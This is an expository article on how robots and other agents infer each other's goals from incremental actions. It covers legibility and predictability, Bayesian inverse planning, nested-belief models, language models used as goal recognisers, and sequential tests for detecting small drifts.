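# How AI agents read each other's small actions: intention, misreading and convention

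## What it means for one agent's actions to be readable by another

Agents that share a space or a task, whether people, robots or computer programs, often have to infer each other's intentions from their actions so far. Two robots working in the same warehouse are a simple example. Researchers in robotics, automated planning, psychology and game theory have each studied parts of this problem.

Robot A is carrying a bin across a ten-metre floor. At the far end are two shelves, one a metre to the left of A's starting point and one a metre to the right, and A has orders to fill the right-hand one. Robot B is also carrying a bin and must leave A's shelf free, but it hasn't been told which shelf that is. A heads straight for its shelf, so after three metres it has moved thirty centimetres to the right. B has to choose a shelf at about this point to avoid standing idle.

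Each of those shifts is an *incremental action*, a small step in a series that has little effect by itself but may matter to others when added to the rest. One shift of ten centimetres changes nothing for B, but ten of them put A in front of a shelf and leave B with only the other one. B is the *observer*, the agent that watches another's actions and draws conclusions from them. Observers can be people or machines, and much of the experimental evidence comes from people watching a robot or looking at a drawing of its route.

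### Legible, predictable, explicable

If B had known that A wanted the right-hand shelf, it would have expected A to take the straight line, since that is the shortest way and nothing stands in it. A's route is therefore highly *predictable*. Predictability is how well behaviour matches what an observer who knows the goal expects. But B does not know the goal, and the straight line is poor evidence of it because the lines to the two shelves start from the same point and separate slowly. After one metre they are only twenty centimetres apart, which is not much if wheels slip and sensors are noisy. *Legibility* is how quickly and correctly an observer can infer an agent's goal from part of its behaviour, and A's route has low legibility until A is well down the floor.

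A could make things easier for B by cutting diagonally to the right over the first metre and then running straight ahead. It would be a full metre off centre almost at once, and B could turn left with some confidence. The detour adds about 36 centimetres to a trip of just over ten metres. B would also not have expected this route from a robot bound for that shelf, so A has given up some predictability to become more legible.

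The distinction between legibility and predictability goes back to Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013). *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* treats legibility as inferring the goal from the action, and predictability as inferring the action from the goal. It models both mathematically, assuming that a rational agent acts efficiently. Experiments supported the models' prediction that the two properties can contradict each other.

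An agent can sometimes make its goal legible without taking a longer route. Suppose robots A and B can move only along grid lines, a metre at a time, and A is heading for the right-hand shelf, ten moves forward and one to the right. The sideways move can come at any point, so A has eleven equally short routes. If A moves sideways first, B can tell where it is going after one metre, but if A leaves that move until last, B can't tell until the trip is over. How much extra distance an agent must travel to be legible therefore depends on the layout. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, by Persiani and Hellström, reports similar variation from running a planning program on standard test problems with a simulated observer. More legible plans were generally less efficient, but the problems differed in how they allowed legibility to increase.

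The planning literature often uses "predictable" in a second, narrower sense, which the grid also illustrates. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, call a plan predictable when its first moves leave the observer with few ways in which it could continue. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on the planning approach, also scores predictability by the number of possible completions. By that definition, A is unpredictable before it moves, even to an observer who knows the goal, because it has eleven equally sensible routes. Once it has moved right, only one is left. The two senses mostly agree, but anyone reading both robotics and planning papers has to check which one a paper uses.

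*Explicability* is a separate property. Behaviour is explicable if it fits the observer's model of the agent, meaning the observer's beliefs about the agent's abilities, its goals and the effort its actions take. *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2015) introduced the notion with the example of a robot that has to darken a bright room. It can adjust the blinds, switch off the lights or break the bulbs. For a robot that can hardly move, breaking the bulbs may well take the least effort. The person who gave the order knows the goal but is still baffled, because she doesn't know that the robot has trouble moving.

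To measure explicability, Zhang and colleagues had people label each action in a plan with the task it seemed to serve. One score they used is the share of actions that get a label. In their worked example, a rover has to store a box and observe two locations. It drives to a box and loads it, and an onlooker would label both actions as collecting. Then it drives somewhere other than the storage area, which is unexpected, but the onlooker could label this as observing because the rover may be making an observation on the way. Then it drives straight back, which the onlooker could not label. Three of the four actions get a label, so the score would be three quarters.

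A's straight line would get the top score here, because B would find nothing odd about it whichever shelf A had in mind. But B would still not know which shelf to leave. In *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020) tested for this gap by showing online volunteers drawings of an office robot that might be fetching coffee or mail. One group saw the start of a route that could lead to either, and the other saw a route that could lead only to the coffee. On a seven-point scale, the first group's average surprise was 2.2 and the second's was 1.9, a difference well within chance. With 32 people in one group and 31 in the other, the test could have missed a modest effect, but the result fits the idea that people can find a route unsurprising without knowing where it leads.

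### Acting and messaging

If A takes the straight line only because it is short, B may learn something from A's movement, but A did not move that way for B's benefit. Omicini, Ricci and colleagues discuss a similar case, a prey escaping a predator, in *A Conceptual Framework for Self-Organising MAS*, a paper on systems of many software agents. They think the prey is not communicating her movements to the predator, because she does not move in order to give the predator the information it gets.

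In their contrasting case, one agent is collecting litter from a road while another agent with the same job watches. The first agent knows it is being watched. It moves exactly as before, but now also uses its work to tell the other "I am cleaning here". The other goes off to clean a different stretch, so the two divide up the road without negotiating.

People often go further and change the movement itself. Vesper and Sevdalis (2020), in *Informing, Coordinating, and Performing*, a review of research on humans, distinguish between information that a movement gives off as a by-product and movement that someone deliberately alters so that a partner can read it. In one experiment they describe, only one member of each pair knew where the next target was. That partner made larger movements towards far targets than towards near ones, which helped the other anticipate where to go. In another,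 pianists playing duets raised their fingers higher when the experimenters restricted what they could hear, and the pair kept time by eye instead. Pezzulo, Donnarumma and Dindo (2013), in *Human Sensorimotor Communication*, give the example of two people carrying a table, one of whom pushes it slightly in the direction where he means to put it down. The push both moves the table and informs the other carrier. A's diagonal start is the same kind of action if A makes it because B is watching.

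An explicit message only communicates. If A broadcasts "right-hand shelf", the broadcast doesn't move the bin, and B can use it only because both robots have the same code, a convention that ties the signal to its meaning. Given the code, a message is faster and more exact than any swerve. But its *literal content*, what it establishes by itself, is only that A sent those words. B must still infer whether A will go to the right-hand shelf, and that inference depends on whether B has reason to trust A, whereas the swerve has at least moved A a metre closer to the shelf.

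An agent's actions are some evidence of its intention, but not proof, since actions can also mislead. A volleyball player can use the same exaggerated movement to signal a pass to her teammates or to deceive an opponent. Sreedharan and colleagues make the general point that an observer cannot tell, from its own position, whether an agent's behaviour is leading it to a true conclusion or a false one.

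### Three ways to get it wrong

B may not notice A's turn. Its tracking software might take a reading for every metre that A travels, compare it with the previous reading, and ignore any sideways shift under fifteen centimetres to avoid reacting to every wobble. If each of A's shifts is ten centimetres, B ignores them all, and A reaches the right-hand shelf without B having registered a turn.

Or B may notice the action and assign it the wrong intention. The clearest evidence comes from another experiment by Sreedharan and colleagues, again with online volunteers and drawings of the office robot. The robot was going for the coffee and could not move backwards, so veering far enough to one side put the mail permanently out of reach. Under the original formulation of legibility, in which the observer picks from a fixed list of goals, this detour is about the best evidence a robot could give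 that it wants the coffee. But the researchers told the volunteers that the robot might have other tasks, and they drew a plant and a trash bin into the scene. Of the 30 people who saw the detour and whose answers counted, 27 decided that the robot wanted neither the coffee nor the mail. Of the 31 who saw the expected route, 28 correctly named the coffee.

Sreedharan and colleagues favour the explanation that people allow for the possibility that the robot has a purpose they have not thought of, or has broken down. A strange enough route shifts their belief towards these possibilities. The study used still drawings and a single layout, and no group saw the detour without the clutter and the hint about other tasks, so it cannot show how much each of these mattered. It does show that exaggeration can backfire. A's one-metre swerve is probably small enough to avoid this problem. A loop around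 the far wall might rule out the left-hand shelf just as firmly, but a human supervisor would think A had broken down.

The remaining mistake is to take chance variation for a signal. For example, A might be rolling forward while it waits for orders, with a worn wheel that pulls it ten centimetres to the right every metre. To B, this looks the same as heading for the right-hand shelf, so B goes left. A is then ordered left too. B inferred an intention from the drift before A had one.

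A designer cannot fix all of this with one adjustment. Lowering B's threshold from fifteen centimetres to five would catch the deliberate drift, but also drift caused by a worn wheel. To tell them apart, B would have to compare how probable such a drift is from a robot with a destination with how probable it is from a robot with a worn wheel, which requires knowing something about A's wheels.

### The observer's part in it

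Legibility depends on the observer's viewpoint as well as the route. A camera behind A captures the full sideways drift. A camera on the right-hand wall points along the direction of the drift, so from there A seems to be doing little except going forward. In *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa objected that programs for generating legible motion had assumed an observer with access to the robot's configuration at every moment, whereas a person watches from one spot, which biases what they perceive.

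Whether an agent's actions are readable also depends on what the observer believes about the agent. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of a robot with an arm sticking out to one side, which takes a roundabout route because the arm might hit a wall on the direct one. An observer who has not considered the arm sees a pointless detour. Persiani and Hellström argue that, to be legible, a robot therefore has to plan using the observer's model of it rather than its own. It has to estimate what the observer thinks it is doing, and if that estimate is far enough off, a plan that is clear according to the robot's estimate will be obscure to the observer.

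Simulations often avoid the difficulty by giving the agent and its observer the same model. In *Policy Regularization for Legible Behavior*, Persiani and Hellström (2021) trained a simulated agent on a seven-by-seven grid with three possible goals in the corners. The agent assumed that its observer valued every action exactly as it did, and it learned to approach its goal along whichever wall pointed to that goal and no other. This shows that the method works for an observer who is in effect a copy of the agent, but not that a person, or a robot from another maker, would understand those routes.

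Machine-learning researchers distinguish *self-play*, in which an agent plays with copies of itself, from *cross-play*, in which it plays with partners that someone trained or built separately, to describe that difference. If A and B run the same program and have practised together many thousands of times, they may have settled on a private rule that a short pause at the start means "right-hand shelf". They would do very well in self-play, but a robot trained elsewhere would not understand the pause.

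So far, the two robots have met only once. If they meet on every shift, they are in a *repeated game*, in which the same parties choose repeatedly and can react to earlier choices. B can then learn A's habits and the effects of its worn wheel, and either robot can respond to a blocked shelf today by blocking one tomorrow. Sreedharan and colleagues restricted their measures to single encounters. For repeated encounters, they cite a conjecture from earlier work that an observer will be less surprised the second time an agent does the same inexplicable thing.

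## How an observer infers intention from a series of small moves

To choose a shelf, robot B has to work out which goal best explains the moves it has seen robot A make so far. Researchers call this *goal inference*. The standard method is *inverse planning*, which reverses ordinary planning by starting from the actions and looking for a goal that would have made them sensible.

In *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009), Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum proposed that people understand each other this way. Volunteers watched animations of an agent moving through a simple maze containing several objects. In one experiment they judged where the agent was heading while it was still moving, in another they judged this looking back, and in a third they predicted what it would do next. The inverse-planning models fitted these judgements well enough for Baker and colleagues to conclude that people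 make roughly this kind of inference, at least about displays this simple.

### From actions to goals

B lists the goals A might have and gives each a starting probability, or prior. Here the possible goals are two shelves, each at 50%. For each goal, B then works out how probable A's latest action would be if A were pursuing it. B multiplies the goal's probability by that figure and rescales the results to add up to 100%. This update is Bayes' rule, and B repeats it after every action.

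To work out how probable an action is, B needs a model of how A chooses. If B assumed that A always took the best action, a single slip the wrong way would rule out the true goal for good. The usual assumption is therefore that the agent is roughly rational, so that it can take any action but takes costly ones less often:

P(a | s, g) = exp(β · Q(s, a, g)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, a′, g))

Here s is the agent's situation, a is the action and g is the goal. Q is minus the total cost of reaching g if the agent starts with a, and the sum runs over every action a′ open to it. The *rationality parameter* β sets how strongly cost affects the agent's choice. When β is zero, the agent acts at random and an observer can learn nothing about its goal from its actions. When β is very high, the agent nearly always takes the best action.

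After t actions, the probability of each goal is proportional to the prior times the probability of every action so far:

P(g | a₁ … aₜ) ∝ P(g) × P(a₁ | s₁, g) × … × P(aₜ | sₜ, g)

Suppose A can only shift left or right at each step, and a shift away from its shelf makes the trip one unit worse than a shift toward it. If β is 0.2, A shifts toward its shelf with probability 1 / (1 + e^−0.2), or about 0.55. If β is 1, the probability is about 0.73.

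A robot's path is often a continuous curve, with no obvious way to cut it into separate actions. For that case, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, ask how large a share of all the routes from the start S to a goal G begin with the piece seen so far, which ends at some point Q. Cheap routes count for exponentially more than expensive ones. Adding up every route is impractical, so they approximate each sum by its cheapest route and get

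P(G | path from S to Q) ∝ P(G) × exp(−C(S→Q) − V(Q, G)) / exp(−V(S, G))

where C is the cost of the path so far and V is the lowest possible cost between two points. The top of the fraction reflects the best trip to G that includes the observed piece, and the bottom reflects the best trip overall. A goal loses probability if the observed piece would have been a wasteful way to set out for it.

In the warehouse, let each metre of travel count as ten units. A starts equally far from both shelves. If it cuts diagonally to a point one metre forward and one metre to the right, it has 9.00 metres left to the right-hand shelf and 9.22 to the left-hand one. The difference of 0.22 metres is worth 2.2 units, and e^2.2 is about 9, so the odds are nine to one in favour of the right-hand shelf and B is 90% sure. If A had gone straight to its shelf, B would be only 55% sure after the first metre and 70%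 sure after three. The ten units per metre serve as β. At one unit per metre, B would be only 55% sure even after the diagonal start.

The path so far took A the same effort whichever goal A has, so that effort cancels out when B rescales the probabilities. Only A's present position affects the result, so B would be just as sure of A's goal if A had walked a lap of the building and ended at the same spot.

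### How many steps B needs

B's tracker might be cruder than this. Suppose it takes a reading every five centimetres and records only whether A has shifted right or left since the last one. A's steering is imprecise, so each step goes right with probability 0.55 if A is aiming for the right-hand shelf and 0.45 if it is aiming for the left-hand one.

A step to the right is then 0.55 / 0.45, or 1.22, times as probable under one explanation as under the other. This is its *likelihood ratio*. A step to the right multiplies the odds by this ratio and a step to the left divides them by it, so the two cancel and B needs to keep only the net count. To be 95% sure, B needs odds of 19 to 1. Fourteen net steps give 1.22¹⁴, about 16.6 (using the unrounded ratio), and fifteen give 20.3. B therefore decides at a net 15 steps either way, and is right 95.3% of the time.

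A takes an average of 136 steps, or 6.8 metres, to get a net 15 steps towards either shelf. Each step adds only 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10 on average to the net count towards the correct shelf. B's final count is 15 towards the correct shelf in 95.3% of trips and 15 towards the wrong one in 4.7%, so it averages 15 × (0.953 − 0.047) = 13.6 towards the correct shelf, and 13.6 / 0.10 = 136. But B has to choose after about three metres to avoid standing idle. By then it has seen 60 steps, typically a net 6 towards the correct shelf, and is about 77% sure.

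If A steers more tightly, so that the probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27, each step has a likelihood ratio of 2.70. Two net steps give odds of 7.3 and three give 19.8, so three are enough. The average number of steps is 3 × (0.952 − 0.048) / 0.46, or about 6, so B can decide after about 30 centimetres on average. Raising β fivefold cuts the wait by a factor of about 23, because B needs fewer net steps and A takes fewer total steps to make each one.

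Now suppose A steers loosely but B believes that it steers tightly. B stops at a net 3 steps, when it thinks it is 95% likely to be right. The true odds at that point are 1.22³, or 1.83 to 1, so B is right only 65% of the time. It also decides after only nine steps on average, so it looks quick and confident from outside.

The opposite mistake does less harm here. If B takes tight steering for loose, it waits until A has taken 15 more steps towards one shelf than the other, when a lead of 3 would be enough. A takes about 33 steps, or 1.6 metres, to build that lead, which still leaves B time to choose, and by then B is almost never wrong. B could also avoid both mistakes by recording A's steps and, once A has reached a shelf, counting how many went towards it. Over a hundred steps, the count would be about 55 for loose steering and 73 for tight, which are easy to tell apart.

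### When the model of the agent is wrong

This arithmetic assumes that A's slips are independent of each other. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), which uses the same formula, notes that the formula can allow for unsystematic departures from the best plan but not for other kinds of imperfect rationality. A worn wheel is a systematic fault. If it sends 55% of A's steps to the right whichever shelf A wants, each step has a true likelihood ratio of 1, and a net 15 steps, or even 50, give no evidence of which shelf that is.

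Agents also make systematic planning mistakes. Under the standard formula, an agent that walks into a dead end and comes back out appears to have wanted something there. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) instead assume that the agent plans with limited effort and replans as it goes. Their program inferred goals accurately even from action sequences with failures and backtracking. It did better than programs based on inverse reinforcement learning, a related method for inferring what an agent values from how it behaves.

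An observer can also be wrong about what the agent is trying to minimize. Dragan and Srinivasa encountered this with HERB, a two-armed robot reaching for one of two objects close together. They had assumed people would expect its hand to go straight to the object. In their online experiment, people did expect this of a dot on a screen and of a human arm, but they expected a straight reach from HERB no more than a curved one. Dragan and Srinivasa then asked five newcomers how they thought HERB would reach, and got five different answers. One thought the hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, another that the robot would move one joint at a time, and another that it would grasp its target from above. Five people are too few to show how common each idea is, but a single cost function clearly didn't describe their expectations.

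The agent may also be acting on a false belief. If A wrongly thinks the right-hand aisle is blocked, it will set off to the left, and B will conclude that it wants the left-hand shelf. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) infers the agent's goal and beliefs together, so the possible explanations include "wants the right-hand shelf but thinks the aisle is blocked". This makes the list of explanations longer, since every goal must be paired with every belief the agent might hold. A designer may not know in advance which of these factors matter. *AutoToM* (2025) leaves that choice to the program, which proposes a model of the agent and keeps adjusting it during the inference.

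### Missing goals and changing goals

Bayes' rule divides 100% of the probability among the goals on the list, even if none of them fits. Suppose A is heading for a charging point midway between the shelves, so that its steps go left and right equally often. Chance alone will bring the count to a net 3 in one direction or the other after nine steps on average. If B expects tight steering, it will then be 95% sure that A is heading for one of the shelves, when A is heading for neither.

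B can add "something else" to its list of possible goals, with left and right steps equally probable under it. But this option is hard to distinguish from the others when A steers loosely toward its goal. B would then need roughly 600 steps to become 95% sure that A wanted the right-hand shelf and was not just wandering, compared with about 30 when A steers tightly.

People seem to consider, without being told to, that a robot may be pursuing none of the goals they expect. Dragan and Srinivasa found that their formula could favour wider and wider detours without limit, since each one counted further against the other goal. Human observers were more inclined to think that the robot was pursuing neither goal as its path became less efficient. This fits how people reacted to the office robot's detour in the experiment by Sreedharan and colleagues.

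Goals can also change partway through. Baker and colleagues open with the example of a woman who is walking down the street, stops, turns round and starts to run. She may be moving erratically, she may have changed her mind, or she may have posted a letter and be heading to her next errand. The standard formula assumes one fixed goal, so it allows only for the first explanation. To cover the other two, Baker and colleagues also built models with goals that can change and models with subgoals on the way to a final one.

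An observer that wrongly assumes a fixed goal is slow to recognise a new one. Suppose A has made a net 15 steps to the right when new orders send it to the left-hand shelf. With loose steering, B needs to see a net 15 steps to the left to return to even odds, and 15 more to be 95% sure of the new goal. A averages 0.10 net steps to the left per step, so this takes an average of 300 steps, or 15 metres, which is longer than the ten-metre floor.

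B can correct for this by allowing some chance at every step that A's goal has changed, which makes old evidence count for less. But this also limits how sure B can become. If B allows a 1% chance per step that A has switched shelves, loose steps stop raising B's confidence, on average, once it reaches about 70%. In the extreme case, where the goal may change at any moment, only the latest movement counts. Baker and colleagues used that version to represent a simple rule of thumb about motion.

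When an agent pursues subgoals, an observer has to interpret its moves differently, because the earlier steps were good evidence of a goal that the agent has now achieved. *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action* (2015) points out that an agent seems to depart from rational behaviour when it finishes one subgoal and starts the next. An observer who expects subgoals can take this apparent departure as a sign that one has ended.

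### What A thinks B will think

So far B has assumed that A pays no attention to being watched, but A may care about B's choice, or even about B's success. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extended inverse planning to such goals, including helping another agent up a hill or getting in its way. If A swerves to make its intention clear to B, B should read the swerve differently than if A thought it was alone. A also has to guess how B will read it.

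*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) sets out a formal model of nested beliefs, the *interactive POMDP*. An ordinary POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) describes one agent that must act without seeing everything about its surroundings, so it keeps a probability for each state those surroundings might be in. In the interactive version, the agent also keeps probabilities for different models of the other agent, which can include the other agent's beliefs about the first agent.

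The nesting starts at level 0, where A drives to its shelf and treats B's movements as noise. At level 1, B reads A's path assuming that A is a level-0 agent, which is the plain inverse planning described above. At level 2, A expects B to read its path that way and may swerve to make its goal clearer. At level 3, B considers that A may have swerved on purpose, to inform or mislead it.

After each observation, an agent in this model has to estimate what the other agent did, what it saw, and how that changed its beliefs. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's example is a game with two doors, one hiding a prize and the other a tiger. An agent that listens hears a growl from the correct side 85% of the time, so two growls from the left make it 97% sure that the tiger is there. But whenever either agent opens a door, the game places the tiger at random again. If the other agent opened a door between the growls,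 the first growl is irrelevant and the listener should be only 85% sure. The only sign that a door was opened is a creak, which is sometimes misleading, so the listener also has to consider whether the other agent had heard enough to risk opening one.

If an agent considers M models of the other at each level, solving the problem at level l requires solving on the order of M^l ordinary POMDPs. With ten models, that is about 10 at level 1 and 1,000 at level 3. Each POMDP is itself hard to solve. If the agent plans over a limited number of steps, the problem is PSPACE-hard, and no known method stays fast as it grows. Without that limit, the problem is undecidable, so no program can solve every case exactly.

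*Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) reduces the computation by tracking a random sample of the possible nested beliefs. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) assumes that the agents can see everything about their surroundings except each other's intentions. The computation at level k is then proportional to k times the number of steps planned ahead times the square of the number of states, so each extra level adds to the computation instead of multiplying it. This assumption might suit two robots on an open floor, but it doesn't fit the tiger game, where the agents can't see which door the tiger is behind.

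Some limits would remain even with more computing power. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi note that an agent which reasons to any fixed level may fail to predict one that reasons further. Reasoning through endless levels doesn't help either, because a perfect model of the other agent would have to contain that agent's model of the first, which would have to contain the first agent's model of the other, and so on.

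### Language models as observers

Even without nesting, a standard inverse planner may have to solve a separate planning problem for each goal on its list. A language model can instead read a list of actions and name the goal that seems to fit. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) tested how well four models do this: OpenAI's GPT-4o, the newer GPT-5.4 and the openly released GPT-OSS-20B, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5-9B.

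The models observed simulated agents. The problems came from four standard planning domains, including one about stacking blocks and one about robots moving containers in a dock. Each model received the rules of the domain, the starting situation, a list of possible goals (about 14 on average) and some or all of the actions from a plan, in order. It had to give each goal a probability, name the most probable goal or goals, and explain its answer. The test had 429 problems at each level of partial evidence and 163 with the whole plan.

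For comparison, the researchers ran a conventional program that uses *landmarks*, actions that every plan for a given goal must include. The program picks the goal for which it has seen the largest share of landmarks. The table gives the percentage of problems in which the true goal was among those named, for each share of the plan shown.

| | 10% shown | 30% | 50% | 70% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
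| Landmark program | 45 | 59 | 69 | 87 | 99 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67 | 69 | 77 | 86 | 97 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47 | 37 | 45 | 55 | 79 |
| GPT-4o | 44 | 32 | 36 | 38 | 45 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3 | 7 | 7 | 21 | 25 |

GPT-OSS led with 10% of the plan visible partly because it named more goals, 4.9 on average against 1.3 for the landmark program, and so was more likely to include the right one. Allowing for this, the landmark program did better on sparse evidence. But GPT-OSS did use further evidence, and with the whole plan visible it named 1.3 goals on average and was nearly always right.

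GPT-4o barely used the evidence. In the dock domain, it saw complete plans of about 52 actions and named an average of 1.9 of about 7 possible goals. Picking that many at random would include the true goal about 26% of the time, and GPT-4o's picks included it 25% of the time. Qwen often returned nothing usable, so its scores are weak evidence of how well it infers goals.

GPT-5.4 did worse when given 30% of the plan than when given 10%, while the number of goals it named fell from 4.6 to 2.0. Gusmão and colleagues describe one case at 30% in which it correctly narrowed the list to four goals, including the true one, then chose a single wrong one. This resembles B deciding after a net 3 steps when it needed 15.

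Some features of the test may have made the models perform worse. The actions shown were scattered through the plan, and the prompt didn't mention that some could be missing, so a model might see an agent put down a block without having seen it pick the block up. Qwen sometimes declared such a sequence impossible and stopped. An observer like B, which watches from the start, has an easier task. The models also had to give their probabilities before their explanation. GPT-OSS wrote between about 7,000 and 11,000 tokens (fragments of words) per problem and GPT-4o only about 900, so GPT-OSS probably did much of its reasoning before it began the required answer. That may explain the gap between them as much as any difference in their ability to weigh evidence.

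A language model can also take over just one part of inverse planning. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026), a robot arm and a person built a structure from nine coloured pieces. Each had a private picture of how the structure should look from their own side, so the robot had to infer the person's picture. For each picture the person might have, a language model predicted what they would plausibly do. It then compared these predictions with what the person had done, and the program used the result in Bayes' rule in place of the usual formula.

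Five graduate students each worked with this robot, with a version that lacked the goal inference, and with one trained beforehand by reinforcement learning. The full version needed fewer steps and received higher trust ratings than either of the others. With only five participants, this is a pilot study. The robot could also talk with its partner, so it may have learned some of what it knew about the picture from what the person said rather than from where they put the pieces.

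## Why small moves go unnoticed

So far B has known that A was heading for one of two goals and has only had to work out which. Often B must first notice that A has changed course. Suppose A normally drives straight down the middle of the floor, and B needs to detect as soon as possible when A starts edging towards the right-hand shelf, a metre to the side. B's measurements contain errors, so a reading slightly to the right may mean that A has moved or that the sensor was off. B therefore has to test statistically whether A's sideways steps average zero or some distance d.

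### How weak evidence adds up

Let s be the standard deviation of B's errors, roughly their typical size, and suppose the errors follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. If B measures a sideways step as x, the likelihood ratio in favour of movement is

exp(−(x − d)² / 2s²) / exp(−x² / 2s²)

The ratios from successive readings multiply, so it is easier to work with their natural logarithms, which add. The logarithm of this ratio is

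(d·x − d²/2) / s²

With d and s both 10 cm, a reading of 14 cm adds 0.9 to the evidence that A is moving, and a reading of 3 cm subtracts 0.2. If A is moving, x averages d, so the evidence grows by an average of d²/2s² per step. If A is going straight, x averages zero, and the evidence falls by the same average amount. Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to a total of about 3, the natural logarithm of 20.

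Abraham Wald's sequential test, from the 1940s, works like B's earlier rule of stopping at a net 15 steps either way, with a running total of this evidence in place of the count. It suits a case in which A was either moving from the first reading or never. If A goes straight for a hundred readings and then turns, B first needs enough new evidence to cancel the old, as it did when A's goal changed partway. E. S. Page's cumulative-sum test of 1954, or CUSUM, avoids this by never letting the total fall below zero. If eₖ is the evidence from reading k, then

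cₖ = max(0, cₖ₋₁ + eₖ)

and B raises the alarm when c reaches a threshold.

Because B never stops looking, chance alone will eventually push c over any threshold. A higher threshold makes these false alarms rarer but lengthens B's wait. The tradeoff is favorable because, according to *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), the delay grows in proportion to the threshold while the time between false alarms grows exponentially. Raising the threshold from 3 to 6 roughly doubles B's wait and makes false alarms about twenty times rarer.

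In 1971 Gary Lorden showed that no rule could do much better than Page's test with the same readings, as *Beyond boundaries* (2024) recounts. If B will accept one false alarm in every γ readings, its average delay in the worst case can't be much below ln γ divided by the average evidence per reading. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies this bound to detecting when a language model starts making things up. Each token supplied an estimated 3.5 units of evidence, so with γ at 100 the minimum delay was only 1.3 tokens. A sideways step a quarter the size of B's typical error supplies about 0.03 units, so the same calculation gives a minimum delay of about 147 steps.

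### Increments and totals

How far A gets before B notices depends on what B measures. Some observers have a sensor that registers only each new sideways step of length d, with a fresh error of s = 10 cm each time. If B is one of these, it gains d²/2s² of evidence per step and reaches a total of 3 after an average of about 6s²/d² steps. If A takes 10 cm steps, that is 6 steps and 60 cm. If A takes 2.5 cm steps, it is 96 steps and 2.4 metres, more than twice the distance to the shelf. Halving the step halves the evidence B gathers over a given distance, because each step provides a quarter as much evidence and A takes only twice as many steps.

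Another kind of observer measures A's position, also with an error of 10 cm, and compares it with the centre line where A started. After k steps A is k·d from the line, so that reading alone is worth (k·d)²/2s² on average. The evidence after n steps is

(d² / 2s²) × (1 + 4 + 9 + … + n²)

The average evidence is 2.5 after two 10 cm steps and 7 after three. With 2.5 cm steps, it is 2.8 after six steps and 4.4 after seven. The table shows when each observer's average evidence passes 3.

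| A's sideways step | Observer of increments | Observer of position |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 6 steps, 60 cm | 3 steps, 30 cm |
| 2.5 cm | 96 steps, 2.4 m | 7 steps, 17.5 cm |
| 1 cm | 600 steps, 6 m | 12 steps, 12 cm |

If agent B tracks agent A's position, taking small steps doesn't help A go unnoticed. A covers less ground before B notices than it would with larger steps, because slower movement gives B more readings along the way.

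This comparison assumes that B knows where A started, knows what size of step to look for, and makes an independent error each time it reads A's position. The first assumption matters least. If B has only one noisy reading of the starting point, it needs 4 steps instead of 3 for the larger step size and 10 instead of 7 for the smaller.

A wrong guess about step size is a more serious problem. An observer looking for 10 cm steps counts steps that average less than 5 cm as evidence that A is going straight, because they are closer to zero than to 10. It could watch A move all the way to the shelf in 2.5 cm steps and become steadily more confident that A was going straight. Both observers have this problem, so in practice B would run several tests at once, each for a different step size, and accept some extra false alarms.

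The second observer has an advantage because the errors in its readings are independent, and each stays the same size while A's displacement keeps growing. If the 10 cm is wobble from slipping wheels rather than sensor error, each wobble stays in A's position and the next one adds to it, so measuring position is no better than measuring increments.

### Alarms, baselines and gaps

Many monitoring systems sound an alarm when a single reading crosses a fixed threshold, rather than adding up evidence across readings. Suppose B measures increments and reacts only to a reading above 30 cm, three times its typical error. While A goes straight, such a reading occurs by chance about once in 740 readings. With 10 cm steps it occurs once in 44, by which time A has typically moved 4.4 metres. With 2.5 cm steps it occurs about once in 340, by which time A has typically moved 8.4 metres. Even then, the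 alarm is weak evidence that A has turned, because it is only about twice as likely as it would have been if A had never turned.

An observer can also miss small moves by shifting its *baseline*, the earlier state or expected behaviour against which it measures change. B's tracker did this earlier when it compared each reading only with the one before. It was then measuring increments instead of position, and with larger errors, because each comparison contains the errors of two readings. If B treats every comparison as independent, it needs 192 steps of 2.5 cm to collect the evidence it could have had after seven with a fixed baseline.

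A baseline that moves gradually has a similar effect. Suppose B's baseline shifts a fifth of the way towards each new reading. If A keeps drifting, the baseline ends up following at a constant distance of five steps. With 2.5 cm steps, the gap settles at 12.5 cm however far A goes, so an alarm set at 30 cm will go off only by chance. With 10 cm steps, the gap grows towards 50 cm and sets off the alarm. To catch slow drift, B could also keep the original baseline, though it becomes misleading once someone has legitimately changed A's route.

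*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes something like a moving baseline in chains of language-model agents, where each agent in effect starts from the previous one's output. A human colleague might stop to check a flawed input, but an agent typically accepts it as a valid premise for its own work, and the error grows as it passes along the chain.

Gaps in observation hurt an observer of increments more than an observer of position. An observer of increments permanently loses the evidence from any step it misses. An observer of position can miss nine steps of 2.5 cm and still get 3.1 units of evidence from a single reading at the tenth. Limited memory has a similar effect. If B remembers only the last 20 increments, steps of 2.5 cm will never give it more than about 0.6 units of evidence on average, or odds of less than two to one.

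A change that several agents share is even harder to notice. Suppose four robots each edge 2.5 cm per step into the same aisle, so that it narrows by 10 cm per step. An observer that tracks each robot's movements separately needs 96 steps to notice. One that pools the evidence from all four needs 24, and one that measures the narrowing directly, with a single measurement error of 10 cm, needs 6. An observer does best by measuring the quantity it needs to know, which here is the width of the aisle.

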